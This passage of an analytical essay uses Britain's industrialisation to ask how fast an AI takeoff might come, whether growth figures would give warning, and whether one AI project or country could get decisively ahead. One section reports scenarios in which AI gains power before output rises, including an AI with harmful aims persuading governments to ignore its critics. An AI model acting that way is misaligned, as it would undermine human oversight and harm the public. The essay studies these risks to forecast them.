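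The model can't show when the escape began. Figures for rents and capital start in 1760, so the model assumes constant exponents before then, and any earlier escape would look like ordinary productivity growth. Rents also don't show why land mattered less. Imports would have had a similar effect, since cotton grown in America used no English land.

### Coal, with and without steam

Bouscasse and colleagues think the main cause was the coal-burning steam engine. They reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules:

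| Source of energy | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Draught animals and people | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

To get as much energy from wood as it got from coal in 1850, the country would have had to burn about 75 times as much firewood as it did in 1700, which is more than forestry could have supplied.

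The timing is good evidence against steam as the cause of the early fall in land's exponent, but weaker evidence against coal. The exponent starts to fall in the 1760s, while in Crafts's estimates steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830. Coal, however, already supplied half of all energy in 1700, before there was a practical steam engine, because people burned it for heat in homes and workshops, and every ton saved some woodland. Crafts's estimates also measure how much steam engines raised output per worker, not how much land coal made unnecessary.

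If coal was replacing woodland well before 1760, though, the escape from dependence on land was more gradual, taking at least two centuries. Steam sped up the last stage by letting coal do mechanical work as well as supply heat. Coal also added to muscle power more than it replaced it, since the energy from animals and people nearly doubled between 1700 and 1850.

### Labour as the scarce input

Modern economies can add machines and buildings much faster than they can add workers. *Explosive growth from substitution* compares the years from 1970 to 2022 with the period from 1600 to 1800. In both, a new sector grew (cities and early industry then, software now), but the economy as a whole still depended on its traditional scarce input. If the comparison holds, AI would remove the labour bottleneck as steam removed the land bottleneck.

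Suppose labour and technology stay fixed, and output depends on labour with exponent *s* and on all other inputs with exponent 1 − *s*. If the other inputs grow by a factor of *k*, output grows by a factor of k^(1−s). Suppose also that the other inputs are initially worth three years' output, and that each year people reinvest a quarter of output and 5% of the stock wears out.

| Labour's share, *s* | Output if other inputs grow tenfold | Output after 50 years of reinvestment | After 100 years | Eventual limit |
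|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 6.3 times | 2.5 times | 4.1 times | 7.7 times |
| 0% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 28 times | none |

At a share of 60%, growth soon stops because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it. At 20%, output can grow much further before it stops, and at zero it can grow without limit. Lowering the share from 60% to 20% makes output after a century about three times as large, and lowering it from 20% to zero makes it another seven times as large.

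The formula favours machines because it leaves out weak links. The essay accepts that labour may be a harder bottleneck to remove than land was, because people do so many different things. Even if AI took over whole industries, spending could shift to sectors that still need people, such as health care.

### Labour's share of income

If AI removes labour as a limit on production, workers' share of income should fall, as land's did. Workers' share has been falling in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% of output in non-farm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all national income. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be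 the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

Most of the decline in labour's share of US national income came before today's AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Haver Analytics, which adjusts the figures for some business taxes, found that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. It saw no sign, up to the first quarter of 2026, that AI had pushed the share down further.

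The next two quarters look different. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies the following shares:

| Quarter | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 54.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

(Barr's speech gives 52.8% for the second quarter, but that figure predates a revision of the data back to 2021. Anyone who compared it with the latest 53.0% would wrongly conclude that the share had risen.)

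A fall of one percentage point in six months is fast, but two quarters are too few to call a trend, and the other data give little sign that labour is ceasing to be a bottleneck. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year, about the same as the average since 1947, while real hourly pay rose by only 1.0%. Land's share in England fell while production surged, whereas labour's share in America has fallen without unusual productivity growth, which fits a shift in bargaining power at least as well as the removal of a bottleneck. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) points to weaker private-sector unions and outsourcing abroad.

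The indicator can also miss automation, because labour's share can hold steady while machines take over more tasks, as it did in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues.

A falling share needn't mean falling wages either. Autor and Kausik (2026) show that in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise pay. In the example above, if the other inputs grow a hundredfold, wages rise about sixfold when labour keeps its 60% share, but about thirteenfold when the share falls to 20%. If they grow only tenfold, workers do slightly better keeping the 60%.

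### Labour in the AI supply chain

The national figure mostly reflects industries that AI has hardly changed. *Explosive growth from substitution* therefore proposes a more direct measure, labour's share in everything needed to supply AI, from designing chips to building power stations. Labour could largely stop limiting growth if the AI sector became most of the economy and its whole supply chain needed few workers. According to the essay, nobody has seriously tried to estimate how much labour that supply chain would need.

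There are figures for one link in the chain. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that three AI companies each spent more on computing power than on everything else combined. The Epoch AI data for 2025 are:

| Company | Total spending | Computing power | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $9.7 billion | 70% | at most 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months | $314 million | 57% | 15% |
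| Z.ai, first half | $312 million | 62% | 23% |

These are shares of spending, not labour's share of income. All three companies spent far more than they earned. MiniMax's staff costs were almost as high as its revenue, and Z.ai's were well over twice its revenue.

The money spent on computing also pays wages further along the chain. Suppose an AI company spends 20% of its budget on staff and 60% on computing, and 30% of the computing bill ends up as wages at chip factories, building sites and power companies. Labour's share of the budget is then 38%, nearly double the 20% in the company's own accounts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee in May 2026 at about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, but these figures leave out workers elsewhere in the chain, so they are a poor guide to how many people the whole chain needs. A fall in labour's share across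 the whole chain over several years would be much better evidence that labour is ceasing to be a bottleneck than a low share at one company.

### Why the escape could be slow or fast

Even with labour's share at zero, the economy in the example grows by only about 3.3% a year. It never slows down, but it isn't explosive. The growth rate is

share of output reinvested / (value of machines ÷ yearly output) − wear

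When the machines needed to produce a year's output are worth three years' output, growth is 0.25/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. If they were worth one year's output, growth would be 20% a year, and if they were worth half a year's, 45%. So how fast the economy grows once labour no longer limits it depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

How suddenly growth changes also depends on how long the bottleneck takes to remove. Land's exponent took a century to fall by about half. Labour's could fall as slowly, or within a few years if AI became able to do most kinds of work at about the same time, as on Hanson's plateau. The essay therefore finds the mechanism compatible both with "AI 2027", a scenario in which an economy of robots grows very rapidly, and with the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will replace people slowly. The mechanism rules out a growth explosion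 driven by software alone, because factories and other equipment take time to build. This suggests that output would rise gradually, though AI's abilities could still improve suddenly.

The supply of chips and data centres may set the pace for a while. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so nearly all of the difficulty is in building and equipping it. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects how quickly AI becomes cheaper than labour to depend partly on whether chip makers can expand production. If they can't, chips would become the bottleneck, as land once was. Labour's share of income could then fall a long way without much economic growth, and that income would go to the chips' owners.

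## Would economic output give advance warning?

Christiano's test uses economic output as the warning sign because people who follow the growth figures would have some time to react if output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one year.

### The test applied to history

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to GWP estimates that come mostly from DeLong. For each doubling of output, the researchers looked for an earlier one that had finished before it began and had taken no more than four times as long. They found two exceptions, both early in the farming era:

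- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less.
- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and had probably never doubled within 24,000 years. At the pace of growth just before farming, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

In another case, output came close to accelerating without advance warning. It doubled in the three centuries after 1300, but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200 and then fallen, so the later growth was partly a recovery.

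The Industrial Revolution isn't an exception, so it counts as a slow takeoff by this test. AI Impacts' page notes that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong", but other figures lead to the same conclusion. Davidson found that in Roodman's data, no doubling of output between 1100 and 1913 was more than 2.7 times as fast as the one before, and the test allows a factor of four.

Population alone also passes the test. It doubled in the century after 1850, so the test requires an earlier doubling within the 400 years before 1850. By Kremer's figures, it grew 2.8-fold from 1500 to 1850. Population would fail only if the world had more than 600 million people in the mid-fifteenth century, over 40% more than the estimate for 1500.

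Britain also passes the test, which matters because a smooth world total could hide a jump in the country where industry began. At Crafts's growth rates, British output doubled in about 30 years from 1830. It had grown 2.7-fold in the previous 70 years, so the earlier doubling took well under the limit of 120 years.

The evidence for the two farming exceptions is much weaker. They depend on a few guesses about prehistoric population, thousands of years apart, which would not show a burst of growth between two dates. If the exceptions are real, they fit Christiano's view that farming is the most convincing case of a small, fast-growing group suddenly dominating the total. That leaves at most one transition with advance warning and one without, too few to say how often output gives a warning.

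### Power before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was corresponding author on the AI Impacts check, later wrote an essay against using GDP to forecast AI or to measure takeoff. He is most concerned about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different lengths of time. Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects them to happen at the same time has to explain why.

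He gives several reasons why control could go first:

- Speeding up the world economy means automating many jobs, which requires AI that costs less than workers. A political faction might happily pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser.
- New products need testing, factories and customers, while a seizure of power can be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.
- An AI with harmful aims might not have to defeat anyone. It could be enough to persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people who warn about it.
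- Rival powers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, so that output hardly changed.

Kokotajlo claims only that these are possible, not that they usually happen. The argument about cost also implies that control would have only a short lead if AI gets cheaper quickly.

He adds that Christiano's test can misclassify a takeoff in either direction. In one of his scenarios, weaker AI has already alarmed everybody and caused smaller accidents, but firms are slow to adopt it, so growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. The test classifies this takeoff as fast, although people had plenty of warning. In another scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and works with a leading technology company to build a human-level AI, which costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI outwits its opponents long before it is cheap enough to transform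 the economy. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the test classifies this takeoff as slow.

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical example. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Gross world product was still close to its old trend, and by his account its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He argues that if AI takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, changes on the scale of colonial conquest could happen before growth visibly accelerates.

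### Was European growth already unusual by 1700?

A commenter on the essay objected that Europe was already growing extraordinarily fast by 1700, and that records for single countries are more reliable than world totals. The first three columns of growth rates below come from the commenter's population figures, and the last comes from the GWP estimates that Kokotajlo used in reply.

| Growth, % a year | UK population | Spanish population | World population | World output |
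|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.41 | – |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by ancient standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold. The usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo answered that an observer would first have suspected a new growth mode in 1700, when output had grown by 0.4% a year for half a century. Growth had been fast at times since 1300, but he attributed this to recovery from disasters. The commenter replied that growth was still unusually fast over a period that included both the disasters and the recovery, such as 1000 to 1500.

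Kokotajlo then agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, and that his imagined observer was "seeming pretty silly". He also concluded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a long gap between the point of no return and faster growth. But he still believed that the point of no return came before 1700.

The GWP estimates partly support each of them. They put growth in world output at 0.11% a year between 500 and 1000, and growth was no faster between 1000 and 1500. The commenter's point therefore holds better for Britain than for the world. But growth between 1500 and 1700 was more than twice as fast as in either earlier period. GWP could be "on trend" in 1700 only because the trend on Roodman's graph was accelerating.

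By 1700, growth figures would have given some warning to anyone who had them. They would not have warned anyone in Mexico of the Spanish invasion in 1519. But the conquerors' advantages came from ships, weapons and disease, long before steam power, so the example shows that power can come before growth, not that industrialization worked this way. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy. He suggests that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine.

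### Steady progress with a late effect on output

Output can also respond late without any secret project or seizure of power, as in Christiano's example of a small automated sector that grows fast.

He worked through a simpler case in an online discussion. Suppose AI does the same work as people, and its output triples every year. Take people's output as 1. When AI's output also reaches 1, the total is 2, and over the next year it grows to 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI's output was only 1/81 and the total was 1.01. Total output therefore almost doubles in those four years, and a little ordinary growth in people's output would complete the doubling and make the takeoff slow. If AI's output grows much faster than threefold a year, takeoff is fast.

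Christiano thought that AI's output was already growing faster than that, though from a very small base. He expected complementarity between AI and people to slow the transition, and gave roughly a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was for outcomes close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10% to a leap with almost nothing in between.

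Christiano thought that some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, mainly because people can value AI research so differently. If AI companies' revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend on how much value statisticians assigned to investments that had not yet paid off.

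### Capability and output in 2026

Tests of AI now show very rapid progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation.

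METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that the people timed on them were new to the work, like a freelancer in the first days of a contract. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that AI can do any job for 27 hours. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score, and models do worse on such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful.

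The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

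American output has changed far less. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but the paper estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

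Imports explain most of the difference. Spending is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that American companies import three quarters of what it buys, including about 90% of the computers. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Much higher figures for the boom usually don't subtract these imports. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure includes the full value of each purchase, and the national accounts subtract imports separately.

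Where the chips are made doesn't matter for world output, because some country's GDP includes them. The United States makes up roughly a quarter of the world economy, so the extra spending comes to about 0.3% of GWP. That is still tiny compared with the growth in Christiano's test.

Furman's estimate covers the effects of building data centres and of higher share prices, but not what AI produces once it is running. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity, though the signs are "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, by the Chinese business reporter 冯 (2026), quotes his estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Furman expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to around 2.5%, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. In his view, most firms hardly use AI yet, some have become less productive while learning to use it, and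 perhaps a tenth have made large gains.

Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), using data up to about June. They find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far, and attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. But they also find that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

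### Why each side claims the same figures

People who expect a gradual takeoff can point to steady progress so far. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. The November figure is somewhat shorter, but it fits a speed-up of existing progress better than a sudden jump. A small, fast-growing AI industry is also what we should expect early in a continuous takeoff. Weak links explain why output lags, just as they explain why steam added little to British growth for decades.

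People who expect a sudden change see the same lag as evidence that powerful AI can arrive in an ordinary economy. Christiano predicted that slightly weaker systems would transform the world before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived. AI already outperforms skilled people at much of the coding in METR's tests, but the world economy is growing at about its usual pace. If overwhelmingly powerful AI is only a year or two away, little time remains for that transformation. Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end also fits these figures.

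A small effect on economic output today can't settle the dispute, since both sides predicted one. It counts against Christiano only if very powerful AI is also close, so the dispute depends largely on how soon such AI will arrive.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test results make AI look much more useful than it is in practice. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from real work inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Some gap is expected, because METR warns that its test tasks are unusually tidy. More importantly, the gap grew between June and October, because horizons in OpenAI's own work rose much more slowly than the extrapolation. This trend covers only five months at one company, but if it continues, AI's small effect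 on economic output is less puzzling, because AI is less useful in real work than the tests suggest.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", use indicators closer to AI research than GDP is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate the speed-up minus one. For an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI, that number is 0.5. Doubling it once makes the engineer twice as fast as without AI, and doubling it again makes the engineer three times as fast. Their other new indicator is AI companies' revenue. Both indicators could rise a long way before GDP does, so they should give earlier warning.

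### Little time for a four-year doubling

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect that a company will probably have AI systems in 2027 that it would choose as researchers over the best human team working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

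The forecasters' most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters convert into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

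The forecasters' own record gives reasons for caution in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. But by November, METR's estimate put AI's effect on research five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They take this as a reason to expect faster progress, but it also shows that their model was unreliable.

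If they are right about 2027, output may not have time to pass Christiano's test. Suppose the world economy grows by 3.5% a year until the end of 2026. The table shows how fast it would then have to grow to double in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

| First one-year doubling begins | Growth needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | 80% in 2027 |
| January 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
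| January 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| January 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

Building data centres won't produce growth like this. Furman calculates that even if spending on them keeps rising by half a percent of GDP every year, it would raise American GDP by only about 0.7% by the end of 2028. Almost all of the growth would have to come from what AI itself produces, and very soon.

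But the group forecasts AI's abilities, and nobody knows how long those abilities would take to raise economic output. White-collar AI would need robots, factories and power stations before the world economy could double in a year. If building them delayed the first one-year doubling until 2035, output could still double between 2031 and 2035, and the takeoff would count as slow. By 2035, AI could have been better than human experts for seven years, so growth figures would give warning of the one-year doubling but not of the AI that caused it.

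## How fast followers caught up with Britain, and what that says about AI leads

Britain industrialised several decades before most of its rivals and passed laws to protect its lead, but it never dominated the world as completely as some people expect the first developer of very powerful AI to. One reason is that other countries copied its techniques, so its history is evidence about how long an AI developer could stay ahead.

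### Machines and mechanics that left illegally

Foreign governments tried early on to acquire British techniques. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, born near Manchester in 1719, worked for the French government for several decades, collecting samples of English tools and products and persuading experienced workmen to take their skills to France. Parliament responded with acts that restricted skilled workers' travel and banned the export of essential machines. The BBC's *Industrial espionage* dates the laws on textile machinery to 1774. According to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, skilled mechanics could not legally leave Britain until 1825, and manufacturers could not export textile machinery until 1843.

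Many skilled workers left despite the bans. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by about 1799. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and had machines of Arkwright's type running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. That was 21 years after Arkwright's patent and 35 years before Parliament let skilled workers emigrate. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) uses Board of Trade records to show that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, however ingenious the officials were. The bans also had opponents in Britain, including the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who complained in the 1830s, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, that they sacrificed the interests of machine makers to those of the manufacturers who used the machines.

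Once exports were legal, the machine makers spread the technology themselves. Clark and Feenstra (2003), in *Technology in the Great Divergence*, describe how firms such as Platt, a maker of textile machinery, sold foreign buyers complete packages that could include machines on trial, technical advice, managers, and skilled workers to train the local staff. Some of these firms exported at least half their output between 1845 and 1870. In nine sampled years between 1890 and 1914, English customers placed only 110 of Platt's 925 orders for ring-spinning frames, a newer type of spinning machine.

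### When the followers caught up

Belgium was the first country on the Continent to industrialise, in the early nineteenth century. France followed more gradually, and the north-eastern United States built up its factories from the 1810s and 1820s. Germany's industry grew quickly from the 1840s, and Japan's after the change of government in 1868. Clark and Feenstra's figures show how far each had come by 1910:

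| Country | Railway miles, 1850 | Railway miles, 1910 | Income per head, 1910 (Britain = 100) | Income per head, 1990 (Britain = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6,088 | 19,999 | 100 | 100 |
| United States | 9,021 | 351,767 | 118 | 136 |
| France | 1,811 | 25,156 | 90 | 105 |
| Germany | 3,639 | 38,034 | 88 | 110 |
| Japan | – | – | 44 | 108 |
| India | 0 | 32,789 | 13 | 10 |

The United States had more railway track than Britain only twenty years after Stephenson's line between Liverpool and Manchester opened, but American incomes took much longer to catch up. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of the British economy* (2022) estimates that the United States overtook Britain in output per head in the 1890s, more than a century after the spinning machines were invented. American industrial workers already produced 50% more than British ones in 1870, and twice as much by 1914.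 American services had also pulled ahead by the First World War. Germany's income per head was still below Britain's in 1910.

American industry was ahead so early that its lead can't explain why the country as a whole overtook Britain later. Broadberry attributes the American and German gains mainly to workers leaving agriculture and to improvements in services. The productivity gap in manufacturing changed much less.

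Late starters grew faster partly because copying an invention is easier than making one. They also had more farm workers to move into better-paid jobs, a source of growth that Britain had largely used up. The United States also developed its own methods of mass production, which used a lot of fuel and raw material, both cheap there, and saved skilled labour, which was scarce. British firms often had good reason not to adopt American techniques. By 1913, 90% of American spindles were ring spindles, against 25% in Britain, where skilled workers for the older machines were plentiful and relatively cheap. Works in Progress therefore rejects the old explanation that British businessmen had become complacent. On this account, a leader can lose its place because the next round of techniques suits a rival better.

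India shows that copying doesn't guarantee catching up. It had more railway track than Britain by 1910 and could buy the same textile machines, but its income per head was an eighth of Britain's. Clark and Feenstra conclude that poor countries had access to the technology but used it much less efficiently, even where Western experts ran the work. They find no good explanation for the difference.

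### How much of the gain Britain kept

Hanson's 2008 blog post *Britain Was Too Small* argues that Britain could not have had an industrial revolution alone. It cites a trade model from *Made in America?* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2008). The model divides the world into Britain, North America and everywhere else, and calculates how much worse off Britain would have been if the other two had shrunk to a twentieth of their size, a change that nearly eliminates trade.

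Without foreign trade, British income per head would have been less than 4% lower in the 1760s. By the 1850s it would have been about 27% lower, because Britain now imported much of its food and sold about 60% of its cotton cloth abroad. Income per head rose by 45% between those decades. Taking 27% off the final level leaves a rise of about 6% (1.45 × 0.73 ≈ 1.06), close to the paper's figure of 5%. Losing trade with North America alone would have lowered income by only 2 to 4%, since other regions could have supplied cotton and bought British goods.

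Hanson concludes that the real unit of the Industrial Revolution was Western Europe, which gained a lot relative to outsiders, while Britain gained little relative to its neighbours. The model doesn't test this, because it has no separate region for Western Europe. It does show that Britain depended on trade, and Clark and colleagues add that Britain passed on much of its productivity gain to the rest of the world as cheaper goods. Incomes in 1910 are better evidence for Hanson's view. French and German incomes were within about an eighth of the British level, while incomes in India and China were far below it.

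The model also takes the new technology as given. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) explicitly does not address whether trade caused the inventions. An isolated Britain might have invented less, in which case even the 5% would be too high.

### A thirty-year lead, shortened

People often conclude from this history that if AI takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, many groups will advance together and none will get far enough ahead to take over. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the comparison but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world.

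Kokotajlo claims that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country was ever 30 years ahead of its actual rivals, but if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

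Kokotajlo also argued that an AI project could keep such a lead. People would still work in ordinary companies and governments, so leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its techniques secret, but far more leaks from a whole economy than from one company.

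One of Kokotajlo's examples contains an arithmetic error. It equates a six-month lead in AI with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if AI progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. Much of that range is below the 30 years that the argument requires.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). The original argument had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the project is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months, even if nothing leaks. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

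How hard it is for a leader to pull far enough ahead to take over depends on where its progress comes from. If every project relied only on its own ideas, they would be like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them would grow, but the lead would stay at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, other projects can use them too, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that the corrected argument supported almost the opposite view, and that takeover becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread among projects. But a company that did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years might still get far enough ahead.

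The leader's lead in doublings is the followers' delay divided by the doubling time, so acceleration helps the leader only if the delay shrinks more slowly than the doubling time. Kokotajlo's claim about leaks and spies is one reason to expect the delay to shrink more slowly, but given the correction, it may not be enough.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson examines a case where acceleration does help the leader. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out his argument for an economy in which AI has restored the feedback loop behind accelerating growth. Each country then follows the hyperbolic formula

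Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and *k* is the same for every country, so the larger economy grows faster and pulls away.

Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and grows by 4% a year, while the other has 40% and therefore grows by about 2.7%. If they share neither goods nor ideas, the formula gives:

| Year | Leader's share of world output | Follower's lag in years | Follower's lag in doublings |
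|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 65% | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 78% | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 93% | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| 24.9 | 99% | 12.5 | 7.0 |

The follower is always 12.5 years behind. That lag equals less than one doubling at the beginning and seven doublings near the end. The gap in doublings grows mostly in the last few years, so the argument only works if growth becomes extremely fast.

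Trade is the first difficulty, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world traded among itself, it would be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson puts the United States and its allies just above half. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5%.

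He thinks AI could also lift the United States above half by itself, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold "during the industrial revolution". A similar rise would give the United States about 70%. But his footnote shows that Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and much of that period came before industrialisation. From 1760 to 1860, British output grew about 5.3-fold on Crafts's figures, while world population grew about 1.7-fold. Unless output per head fell elsewhere, Britain's share can't have risen much more than threefold. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would reach half of the world economy but not exceed it.

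A country that cut itself off would also have to replace everything it imports. Essential steps in chip-making, for example, take place in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden break could reduce output on both sides by two-thirds, compared with a 27% loss in the model of Britain without trade. An economy that doubled every year would still recover in about 19 months. He expects a leader to prefer separating gradually, or to use the threat of separation to get better terms of trade.

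Davidson is least sure about copying. Followers can buy products and take them apart, hire people, spy, or train their own AI on the answers the leader's AI gives. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing how its results improved with more computing power. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, where most factories and workers are. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the robots then stay in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the country richer, as Britain's Parliament did with textile machinery.

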